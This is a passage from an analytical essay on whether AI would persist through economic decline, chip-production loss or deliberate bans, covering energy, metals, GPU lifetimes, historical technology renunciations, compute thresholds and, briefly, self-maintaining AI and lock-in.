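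The supply is also large compared with what AI uses. In 2024 nuclear reactors produced about 9 per cent of the world's electricity and solar panels about 7 per cent. Solar output rose by about 470 terawatt-hours from the previous year, which was more than all the world's data centres consumed. Uranium is a finite stock, as Halloy and colleagues point out, but sunlight isn't. The lower of their two figures for solar panels is an average of 10 megawatts per square kilometre. At that rate, supplying the 50 gigawatts or so that data centres drew on average in 2024 would have taken 5,000 square kilometres of panels, about twice the area of Luxembourg.

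Those panels would need batteries or another source of power at night, and both panels and batteries wear out. Greer writes in *The Future is a Foreign Country* that panels also come from factories almost as complicated as those that make chips. Hydroelectric dams don't need such complicated factories. Engineers were building dams in the nineteenth century, and they now supply about 14 per cent of the world's electricity.

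Purifying the silicon for an AI chip takes little energy compared with what the chip later uses. Halloy and colleagues, who give purification as an example of the hidden demands of electronics, estimate that it takes about 10^10 joules per kilogram. A standard silicon wafer weighs about 130 grams and has room for about sixty of the largest AI chips, so purification takes about 6 kilowatt-hours per chip. An NVIDIA H200 at full load uses that much in less than nine hours. The rest of the manufacturing takes considerably more energy, but a society with enough electricity to run AI chips would also have enough to make them.

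### Whether the metals would run out

Production of a mined resource peaks long before the resource runs out. Forecasts of peaks can also be wrong. American oil production peaked in 1970, much as the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted, but it passed that record in 2018 because drillers had learned to extract oil from shale. Halloy and colleagues cite metal forecasts based on Hubbert's method.

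Recycling supplies 24 per cent of the metal that industry uses in the European Union. Recyclers recover only a very small share of many of the rare metals in electronics, because each device contains so little of them. Michel and Frenkiel argue that much better recycling would hardly help. They conclude that recycling 80 per cent of a metal whose products last ten years would delay its depletion by only twenty years if demand grew by 4 per cent a year.

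The calculation is correct, and its result depends heavily on how fast demand grows. Scrap comes from products made ten years earlier, when demand was about a third lower, so it covers only 54 per cent of what industry needs now, and mines have to supply the rest. With demand growing by 4 per cent a year, mining returns after twenty years to the level at which it would have started without recycling. If demand stayed level, scrap would cover 80 per cent of it and the ore would last five times as long. If demand fell by more than about 2.2 per cent a year, scrap would cover all of it. In an industrial decline of the kind Greer describes, old machines could therefore supply metal to a shrinking electronics industry for a long time, provided people still had the skill and equipment to separate the metals.

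Chipmakers could also use fewer metals. A chip of the 1980s contained about a dozen elements, compared with around sixty in recent ones. Its wiring was aluminium, and silicon and aluminium are the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust after oxygen. The exotic metals make chips faster and smaller, so manufacturers would give up a great deal of performance without them. Halloy and colleagues are right that good substitutes are often lacking for today's products, but a society content with much slower computers would have more choice of materials.

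### How much AI a poorer world could run

AI can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. If it used a quarter of data centres' electricity in early 2025 and its consumption doubled every year, within about eight years it would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2025. Holding AI at its present size is physically possible, but it requires an economy rich enough to keep replacing the equipment. If Greer is right about the next few centuries, the largest data centres would probably be among the things lost.

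A much smaller amount of AI could still do a lot, because the same performance keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents to answer a question using a model that scores 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

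Suppose the electricity available for AI drops by 99 per cent. If the electricity needed to run a model of a given ability falls in proportion to its cost, at 13-fold a year, less than two years of progress would make up for the loss. People could then run as much AI as before the drop, with models as capable as those they had then. The assumption is generous, because prices also reflect competition and investors' willingness to lose money. So far, people have also responded to cheaper AI by using more of it rather than saving electricity.

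Costs would stop falling if research stopped, but some of the gains already made would survive a society's decline. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which a poorer society might not be able to replace. Another part comes from better training, which lets a small model do what only a large one could do before. People can keep that improvement by copying the model's weights, which costs almost nothing, whereas the buildings and roads in Greer's theory cost more to maintain as they age.

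Keeping some AI running would take little power. If solar panels produce 10 watts per square metre, the sixteen chips that ran Kimi K3 for an office would need about 1,100 square metres of them, the area of four tennis courts. A laptop running a small model would need about five square metres, or a share of the power from a village waterwheel. A few such machines would be enough for AI to persist, but they could not replace today's industry.

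Halloy and colleagues would reply that even a laptop contains silicon purer than any lasting technology should require. But it is physically possible to purify silicon with solar or hydroelectric power for as long as the sun shines. A poorer society would have more trouble finding enough customers to pay for a chip factory.

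## How long AI would survive if chip production stopped

ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only company that sells the machines that print the finest patterns on AI chips. In these extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, a laser hits droplets of tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The latest light sources do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors rather than lenses, and each mirror has more than 100 layers. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, which was enough for chipmakers to experiment with but far too little for a factory.

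### What a fab needs

Lithography is only one stage of chipmaking. Resilience's *The fragility of microprocessors* (2006), an essay by a computer systems engineer, describes a silicon wafer going through about 450 processes, totaling several thousand steps. The newest chips take even more. Some steps tolerate only one particle per cubic foot of air, while city air has about five million and a person walking briskly sheds 7.5 million a minute. If a machine overheats the wafer or misaligns a layer, the fab usually has to throw the chip away, even after thousands of correct steps.

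Evertiq (2025) reports that more than 50 countries contribute to the chip supply chain, and about 25 of them are directly involved in making an average chip. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

Stratechery's *A Chance to Build* points out that chipmakers need a large market to cover their fixed costs. The same is true of ASML, which spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, or 14 per cent of its €32.7 billion in sales. If sales fell by 80 per cent, the same research would take up 72 per cent of them. ASML could cut most of the research if it only kept making its existing machines, but it would still have to pay for its factories and specialists.

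### Where one failure would stop production

All of ASML's lenses and mirrors come from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML warns investors that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss stopped producing them for a long time. Many of its other parts also come from only one supplier each, because maintaining a second would often cost too much. Two customers account for 38 per cent of ASML's sales, so losing either would also hurt it badly.

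Chipmaking itself is nearly as concentrated. In 2023 the Hoover Institution counted three companies that could commercially make processors with features below 10 nanometres: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. China's SMIC has since joined them. The OECD found that five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) had 87 per cent of the world's capacity for all kinds of chips in September 2025.

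The chip industry has so far been more resilient than the 2006 essay predicted. The essay expected the loss of a single supplier of specialised equipment or pure chemicals to halt the assembly line. In March 2022 the two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon shut down because of the Russian invasion, but fabs kept running on stocks and gas from elsewhere. Neon was easier to replace than ASML's mirrors would be, because other countries already knew how to purify it, while only one company can make the mirrors.

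China's attempt to build its own EUV machine gives some idea of how long a replacement would take. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters investigation of the project, which is part of a six-year national programme. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from old ASML machines. By early 2025 it had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

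The light source alone could take years more. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a 15-watt source from the Chinese startup Langdao Silex, which expects to take another three to five years to commercialise it. Some of ASML's earlier machines had sources of 125 to 150 watts, and even those were too weak for mass production. So replacing this one machine takes roughly a decade, even for a rich country with experienced engineers and examples to copy. If ASML closed, chipmakers could use their existing machines in the meantime, but only while spare parts lasted.

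### The smallest economy that could make chips

In 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining the current level of technology takes between 100 million and a billion people. He chose a billion as the upper limit because that was roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, which did nearly all the work (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, 2010). For the lower limit, he reasoned that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and that even a speciality with only 500 people has to train about 20 newcomers a year, which also requires teachers (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*). Stross didn't add up all the specialities, so 100 million is an informed guess.

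In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* (2025), the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q, argues from history instead. The industrial countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed, and their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980. He also makes an estimate based on the United States, where trade is only about 20 per cent of output. He adds the foreigners who supply American imports, and the people who supply those foreigners, to the US population and gets a total of about 600 million people.

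Trade's share of output is a poor measure of dependence, though. ASML's worldwide sales equal about a tenth of 1 per cent of American output, but American fabs can't make the most advanced chips without its machines. The 1980 comparison is stronger evidence, but it shows only that a billion people could support the production of 1980-era chips.

One of John Q's readers guessed that automation could reduce the minimum population to between 500,000 and a million people, but nobody has come close to testing this. East Germany, with about 17 million people, may be the best real example of a small chipmaking country. In the 1980s it produced copies of the Z80, a simple American processor, and in 1988 it unveiled its own one-megabit memory chip. It spent enormous sums, smuggled in much of the equipment and was still years behind. A small country can therefore make simple chips if somebody else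 makes the machines. Leading-edge chips probably need several hundred million people, mainly because they need so many customers. If the world's population fell by 80 per cent, as in Hanson's ten civilisations, the remaining 1.6 billion would still exceed all these estimates.

### A world with no new chips

In May 2025 a Google researcher and reverse engineer who posts as LaurieWired imagined that people forgot how to make processors, and that no more chips were manufactured after "Zero Tape-out Day". In this scenario, as TechSpot describes it, computer prices soar within a year, cloud companies can't expand and the most advanced chips start to degrade. A black market then develops, where server processors are worth more than gold, and older chips outlast newer ones. After thirty years, computing is back to the level of the 1970s or 1980s. The elite use iMacs from around 2000, and everyone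 else uses Game Boys and Commodore 64s. The modern internet is gone, so people carry files to one another on solid-state drives.

Prices would certainly jump, but the final stage doesn't fit the number of computers in the world. Commodore sold between 12 and 17 million Commodore 64s, and well over a billion PCs are in working order today. If only one PC in a hundred survived for thirty years, the survivors would be about as numerous as all the Commodore 64s ever sold, and thousands of times faster. Solid-state drives are unlikely to survive, because they consist of chips and gradually lose their data when left without power.

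John Carmack, who wrote the graphics engine for the game *Doom*, replied that much of the world could run on outdated hardware if programmers made efficiency a priority, and that scarcity would push them to rewrite sprawling web services as single compact programs. This would help AI mostly by freeing computers from other work, since the software that runs AI models already uses its hardware fairly well.

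### How chips wear out

LaurieWired expects advanced chips to fail first because of electromigration. The wires inside a chip are so thin that the current slowly pushes their metal atoms along. Atoms pile up in some places and leave gaps in others, until a wire breaks or touches its neighbour. In the 1960s James Black, an engineer at Motorola, worked out how long a wire should last:

lifetime = A j^(−n) exp(E/kT)

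Here j is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area, and T is the temperature in kelvins. E is the energy an atom needs to move, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10^−5 electronvolts per kelvin. Engineers find A and n by testing samples of the wiring.

If E is 0.9 electronvolts, cooling a chip from 85 to 65°C (358 to 338 kelvins) multiplies the wire's lifetime by exp[(0.9/k)(1/338 − 1/358)], or about 5.6. If n is 2, halving the current density as well multiplies the lifetime by another 4, for a total factor of about 22.

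A chip run at half speed draws roughly half the current and does half as much work a year, but if it lasts 22 times as long, it does 11 times as much work in total. Owners who knew no replacements were coming would therefore have good reason to run their chips slowly and keep them cool.

Thinner wires are more vulnerable to electromigration, as LaurieWired says, because the same current has a higher density in them. But designers use Black's equation to limit the current so that the wires should last for the chip's intended life, commonly about ten years at high temperature. Electromigration is therefore unlikely to cause noticeable losses within a year of Z-Day. LaurieWired also suggests that people could adapt the Motorola 68000, a processor from 1979, to run for thousands of years. That figure accounts only for wear inside the silicon, and damp can still corrode a chip's contacts. The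 oldest integrated circuits are about 65 years old, so nobody has seen how they age over centuries.

### How often AI chips fail

AI chips seem to last much longer than critics of the industry often claim. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the popular figure of "three years at most" to one anonymous Google engineer quoted in a tweet. Google has said that some of its own AI chips still run at full load after eight years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired a server with A100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2020.

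The longest detailed record of GPU lifetimes comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation and found that survival depended heavily on cooling. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and *SSH-Net* (2026), which analysed the same data, confirms that GPUs in the bottom section outlived those at the top. Goedecke reads the survival charts as showing that over 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom section lasted three years. After six years, survival was above 90 per cent in the coolest positions there and above 60 per cent in the warmest.

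Heat shortens lifetimes in Black's equation too, but it also speeds up many other kinds of damage, so Titan's record doesn't show that electromigration caused its failures. Titan's operators had to make three large rounds of repairs for faults in the parts around the chips, two on the GPUs' mechanical assemblies and one on their circuit boards.

Newer GPUs draw more power and may not last as long. Meta reported 419 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 30.1 per cent of the interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused 17.2 per cent. If each of these faults had permanently disabled a GPU, about 8 per cent of the GPUs would have been lost each year. In practice, many faulty GPUs recover. *Leto* (2026) cites ByteDance's finding that restarting a job on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it fixed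 73 per cent.

A later job at Meta did better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on about 32,000 GPUs. With the usual eight GPUs per server, GPU and memory faults would come to about 3 a year for every 100 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher hardware failure rate at IBM, 2 to 5 per cent a month, and notes that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate is for servers and none could be repaired, IBM would lose between 22 and 46 per cent of its servers in a year.

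GPUs probably last longer under lighter use. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) compared two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 A100 GPUs. The first had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the second had 2.3. Staff also replaced GPUs about three times as often in the first cluster. The researchers suggest that the first cluster's workloads were harder on its GPUs.

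### Which parts fail first

In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, memory was the largest single cause of interruptions:

| Cause | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | 18.0% |
| The GPU's processor | 7.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Cooling | 0.3% |

Power supplies aren't on Meta's list, probably because servers have spares and can keep working when one fails. The same may be true of fans. A firmware bug caused many of the drive failures, so the figure for drives may overstate how quickly they wear out.

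Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found the reverse for memory on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Over 855 days, memory errors were more than 30 times rarer than errors in the rest of the GPU. One reason may be that Delta used mainly older GPUs. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100s. Many of Delta's errors needed only a reset or a reboot, and its GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time.

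After Z-Day, the most serious failures would be in parts that nobody could replace. A workshop can make a fan, and a factory that can't make chips can still make most of a power supply. But an AI chip's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so serious damage to either usually means losing both. Hard disks typically fail at 1 or 2 per cent a year and need chips of their own, though people could take those from broken disks. With enough care, electronics can last for decades. The Voyager space probes still use the computers they had at launch in 1977. When a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed in 2023, engineers moved the software stored on it to other parts of the memory.

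Suppose the world has ten million AI chips on Z-Day and loses a fixed share of them each year. The first two rates below come from the Meta jobs, and the third is roughly the yearly loss at the warmest positions in Titan's bottom section between their third and sixth years.

| Yearly loss | Left after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.4 million | 4.0 million | 480,000 |
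| 8% | 4.3 million | 820,000 | 2,400 |
| 15% | 2.0 million | 76,000 | 1 |

Real chips would fail more often as they aged, as Titan's did, but their owners would also run them more gently and combine parts from broken machines. The figures for 100 years are far less reliable than the others because no AI chip has been in service for even 20 years.

### Whether older fabs would take over

LaurieWired gives no reason why chipmaking would end, and most realistic causes would leave some fabs open. If every EUV machine broke down, for example, fabs that use older processes could carry on. In 2019, less than 5 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity was for features below 10 nanometres, according to the Hoover Institution.

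Not all older fabs could switch to making processors. The OECD warns that a fab designed for power-control chips, for example, can't make advanced processors or memory. Converting one would take new equipment and probably years of work. But some older fabs already make processors, and AI doesn't need the newest kind. NVIDIA's GeForce 8800 GTX, a graphics card from 2006, was made with a 90-nanometre process that doesn't need EUV. It had 768 megabytes of memory and could read about 86 gigabytes a second. Three of these cards could hold a model with 4 billion weights, which takes up 2 gigabytes. The cards have to read every weight once for each token, so they could generate at most about 40 tokens a second, though even a tenth of that speed would be useful.

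AI would probably survive if the world lost only its most advanced fabs. Even if older fabs couldn't make AI chips, millions of existing AI chips would probably keep working for the decade or so it takes to replace an EUV machine, which the most advanced fabs depend on. Existing chips would not be enough if a worldwide industrial collapse also closed the older fabs and lasted longer than the chips did.

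### A likely order of events

If no fab ever reopened, the largest training runs would probably end within 5 to 15 years. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart can take 10 minutes, leaving 44 per cent of the time for training. If the failure rate doubled as the GPUs aged, the job would spend all its time restarting. Their new method restarts only the affected group of GPUs and cuts the delay to three minutes, which would leave about two-thirds of the time for training even with twice as many failures. Smaller jobs would be possible for longer because they fail less often. Kokolis and colleagues found that a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, compared with 47.7 days for a job on eight. Owners might stop large training runs sooner to save their chips for paying customers, unless they expected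 a new model to be much more efficient.

Mass use of AI might last 10 to 30 years, at rising prices. People could extend this by pooling old chips. A note by the investment adviser Yardeni Research describes networks that run AI on idle chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers (Fortune, 2025). These networks are slower than a data centre but can keep running when some machines fail. But they need the internet, whose routers would also be wearing out. Phones can run small models without the internet, but their memory and other parts would eventually fail.

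Small models on rationed or older chips could last 30 to 100 years, perhaps longer. A village could run one computer for an hour a day and keep spares in dry storage, where electromigration stops because no current flows. A little AI would remain even in LaurieWired's last stage, since a hobbyist has already run a 260,000-weight model that writes children's stories, very slowly, on a Commodore 64 with extra memory.

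## Giving up AI on purpose

People could also choose to give up AI while the chips still worked. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said in a 1932 speech about bombing that "We have never known mankind go back on a new invention". He therefore thought it impossible to abolish flight, which he said complete disarmament would require. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which quotes the speech, describes what governments of the period managed instead, such as a treaty that limited how many warships the great powers built.

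A worldwide ban on AI would have to hold among rivals, because a country that secretly kept AI could gain an advantage. Inspectors would have to find violations, and somebody would have to be strong enough to end those violations. Each new generation would also have to choose to keep the ban. To have an even chance of lasting 300 years, a ban needs about a 93 per cent chance of surviving each thirty-year generation. If any of twenty countries could end it independently, each would need to be about 99.7 per cent likely to keep it through each generation.

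### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous counterexample to Baldwin is in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), where Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms for more than two centuries after 1637 and went back to the sword. He thought this proved that people can control technology. In *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a reviewer for Dartmouth Alumni Magazine wasn't convinced that the example of a peaceful feudal country, closed to outsiders, could prove anything so general.

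Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the Japanese kept their guns. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects the evidence from local records. In 1641, villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 2,173 firearms. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 and the warrior class had 200. After a major uprising in 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639. Whether the Japanese had guns is a major point, although an article from the Nippon Foundation says specialists dismissed Perrin's book over a few minor factual errors.

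The main thing people in Tokugawa Japan gave up was shooting at each other. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) found that for much of the period villagers treated guns as farm tools, for killing or scaring off animals that damaged crops. From the 1840s, fear of outlaws led people to see guns as weapons again. In 1610 the government had threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding that lords and protesting villagers would not fire on each other. Villages kept close control of their guns, and one took a gun from a man it considered selfish and gave it to somebody more trustworthy.

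Perrin was partly right about gunmaking. The gunsmiths of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year around 1700, because Japan was at peace and the government restricted sales. A similar policy would restrict AI without ending it.

Japan did largely disarm its civilians later, under foreign occupation. By the end of March 1946, the authorities had collected about 396,000 rifles and 898,000 Japanese swords, and occupying troops had inspected some homes. Japan kept the ban after it regained independence in 1952, with exceptions for licensed hunting guns and valuable swords. The ban has lasted eighty years, most of them without an occupying army to enforce it. But it applies only to civilians and began with a military defeat.

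### Ships, biological weapons and cloning

Ming China gave up a technology for a time. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven government fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. The court then stopped the voyages, which were expensive, and later made it a crime to build large seagoing ships. Chinese merchants kept trading illegally, and in 1567 the court legalised much of their trade. China's decision did not bind other countries, and Portuguese ships had reached its coast by the 1510s.

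The treaty against biological weapons came into force in 1975, and nearly every country has joined, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. If a treaty on AI had no inspectors, a government could hide a data centre at least as easily as the Soviet Union hid its laboratories.

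No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning, but the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it isn't binding. The taboo has therefore lasted thirty years without a global treaty. It has been easy to keep, though, because few people want a clone and the procedure would be dangerous for the child.

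In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) uses cases like these to argue that economic pressure is weaker than people think. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back, including genetically modified food, fracking and the genetic manipulation of humans. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace also points out that people often act alike without a treaty. For example, even people who think Victorian clothes look better rarely wear them in the street, because it would seem odd.

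AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people gave up a large benefit because of ethical concerns or risks to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

| Technology | Resisted since | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | 1974 or 2006 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
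| Nuclear power, in some countries | 1964, 1987 or 2011 | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone |

These cases are good evidence that people can forgo a lot of money for a few decades. They are weaker evidence that people can do so for centuries, because the oldest began in 1964. Two of the three also concern things that people never did on a large scale, whereas AI is already in wide use. A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias noted that the United States alone has 94 working nuclear reactors, in reply to a discussion there that gave nuclear power as the classic example of a technology that opponents had blocked indefinitely.

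Another comment there pointed out that past bans were regional, so people could see what they were missing by looking at places without one. A global ban would be easier to maintain because voters could not see what AI was doing for a neighbouring country, and so would have less reason to demand it.

### How the Amish choose

Amish communities have limited their technology for about a century, longer than any of AI Impacts' cases. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, each church district has an *Ordnung*, a set of mostly unwritten rules, which members promise to obey when they are baptised as adults. Leaders update the rules as new devices appear, and members discuss the controversial ones at meetings. Every congregation affirms its rules twice a year, before communion. Members who break their promise can be excommunicated.

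The Amish judge a device by how it would affect their community. Peaceful Societies, a website about nonviolent communities, quotes a minister who says they try to find out how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church". A horse and buggy keeps young people closer to home than a car, which would let them leave for town whenever they liked. Many districts let carpenters run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, partly because no one has found a way to power a television with it. Some put telephones in roadside booths, where people can make business calls without interrupting family life.

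The Old Order Amish use technology selectively. They generally forbid members to own cars, televisions or personal computers, or to take electricity from the public grid. But they hire drivers, buy gas grills and run calculators and copying machines on batteries, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*. In *How the Amish Let Technology In Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems describes devices made for such communities, including a word processor with no internet connection, games or sound, and a mobile phone built from a landline handset and a bulky adapter that plugs into a car's cigarette lighter. The phone can't send texts, and everyone nearby can hear the call.

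Some Amish people already use AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a young man in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church bans smartphones. He called ChatGPT from his flip phone to ask about an excavator. Others use it for contracts and business emails, and according to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, one minister used it to help with a Valentine's note to his wife. A local historian estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried AI, which comes to under 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

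These communities handle renewal well because each generation makes the promise for itself and then repeats it twice a year. They have more trouble detecting violations. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* raises the question of how a bishop can tell whether somebody has given up a smartphone or just hidden it. Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it. AI is even harder to police because anyone with an ordinary telephone can reach it. If insular religious groups inherit a shrinking world, as Hanson expects, the Amish record suggests that they would restrict AI more often than give it up entirely.

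### Proposals for a halt

The most detailed current proposal for halting AI development would leave most existing AI in use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than humans as a danger to human survival. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings such AI closer. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the plan describes how each would check on the other. The halt would last until development could continue safely. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist.

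Other people have called for an indefinite limit on the computation used to train any one model, which could last for centuries but would still allow smaller models. Supporters of restraint also disagree about how far to rely on it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports holding back AI's capabilities, but not at the expense of research on making AI safe.

Official steps have been much smaller. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting an AI to behave as its developers intend). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two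 or three days.

One bill in the US Congress would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and a discussion draft would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither is law. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

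All of these are pauses, limits or talks about limits, and no government has proposed giving up AI permanently. They matter here mainly because a permanent ban would need the same inspectors and agreements, which countries have barely begun to create.

### How a limit on computation erodes

Many proposals would limit computation, because large training runs need conspicuous data centres. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An NVIDIA H200 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would take about a month to complete a run of that size.

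The difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at C0 has to fall at the same rate to keep forbidding the same thing:

threshold after t years = C0 / g^t

If the number of operations needed halves each year, g is 2. A threshold of 10^26 operations then has to fall to 10^20 in about 20 years, since 2^20 is about a million. At that point, one H200 chip could do the forbidden training in three days.

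Most current estimates are faster than that. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The threshold would reach 10^20 in about 12.6 years at the slowest of these rates and 3.4 years at the fastest. The paper concludes that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The estimates vary so widely partly because efficiency is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a direct method of finding later models that match an older one's abilities and comparing how much computation each took to train. Gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a gain of only about 7.9-fold for very small models, compared with about 3,360-fold in its overall estimate. If the larger gain took a decade, it averaged about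 2.25-fold a year, close to the simple yearly halving.

Most of the measured gain came from one change, the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A threshold might therefore work for years and then suddenly be far too high because somebody invented a better design. But researchers restricted to small models might not notice a better design, since its advantage could be slight until they tried it on a large model.

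### Bans that would erode more slowly

A ban on making chips could slow the search for efficiency as well as the training runs, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with an equation much like Jones's for a shrinking population, but with computing power for experiments (E) in place of people. In a simple version, if A is training efficiency,

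growth rate of A = k E A^(−β)

where k is a constant and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a ban keeps E constant, and efficiency starts out improving at a pace that would double it every year. The result then depends heavily on β:

| β | Efficiency gain after 20 years | Time for a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million-fold | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 6,000-fold | 43 years |
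| 0.5 | 63-fold | 2,900 years |

These values of β are only illustrations. E would fall as old chips failed, which would slow progress further. But the model assumes that computing power limits research. If people or AI could find large improvements just by thinking, the threshold would have to fall faster.

Chip factories are much easier to find than training runs, because there are few of them and they depend on few suppliers. But closing them would not remove the chips already in use, many of which could keep working for decades, so inspectors would have to track those as well.

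The ban would also have to cover much more than today's AI chips. As training became more efficient, weaker processors could train the same models, so a ban on AI chips alone would become less effective over time, as a computation threshold does. A ban on all processors would avoid this problem, but people would have to give up new phones, computers and most modern machinery. Few countries would accept that unless they thought the alternative was catastrophe.

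A sincere moral or religious taboo would be easier to enforce and would not depend on a threshold. People who believe it is wrong to make an artificial mind have no reason to change their minds when computation gets cheaper. A taboo can still weaken as children question what their parents believed, and cheaper AI would make the taboo easier to break in private. Some people would break even a very strong taboo, just as some people commit murder although every society condemns it. AI would persist if a few people secretly kept it running.

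Those few people would eventually run out of working machines if nobody made new ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented once their designers died without successors, and the same could happen to chipmaking. A ban that closed every chip factory might therefore need to last only about a century for AI to be lost. A ban with a 93 per cent chance of surviving each generation would have about a 79 per cent chance of lasting a century.

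## AI systems that maintain themselves

Today's AI depends on people, who could lose the skills, run out of money or ban it. The strongest case that AI will last rests on future systems that could do these people's work themselves. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, published by Forethought, that such AI would make *lock-in* possible, where an institution or a set of goals becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. They argue that an institution staffed by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

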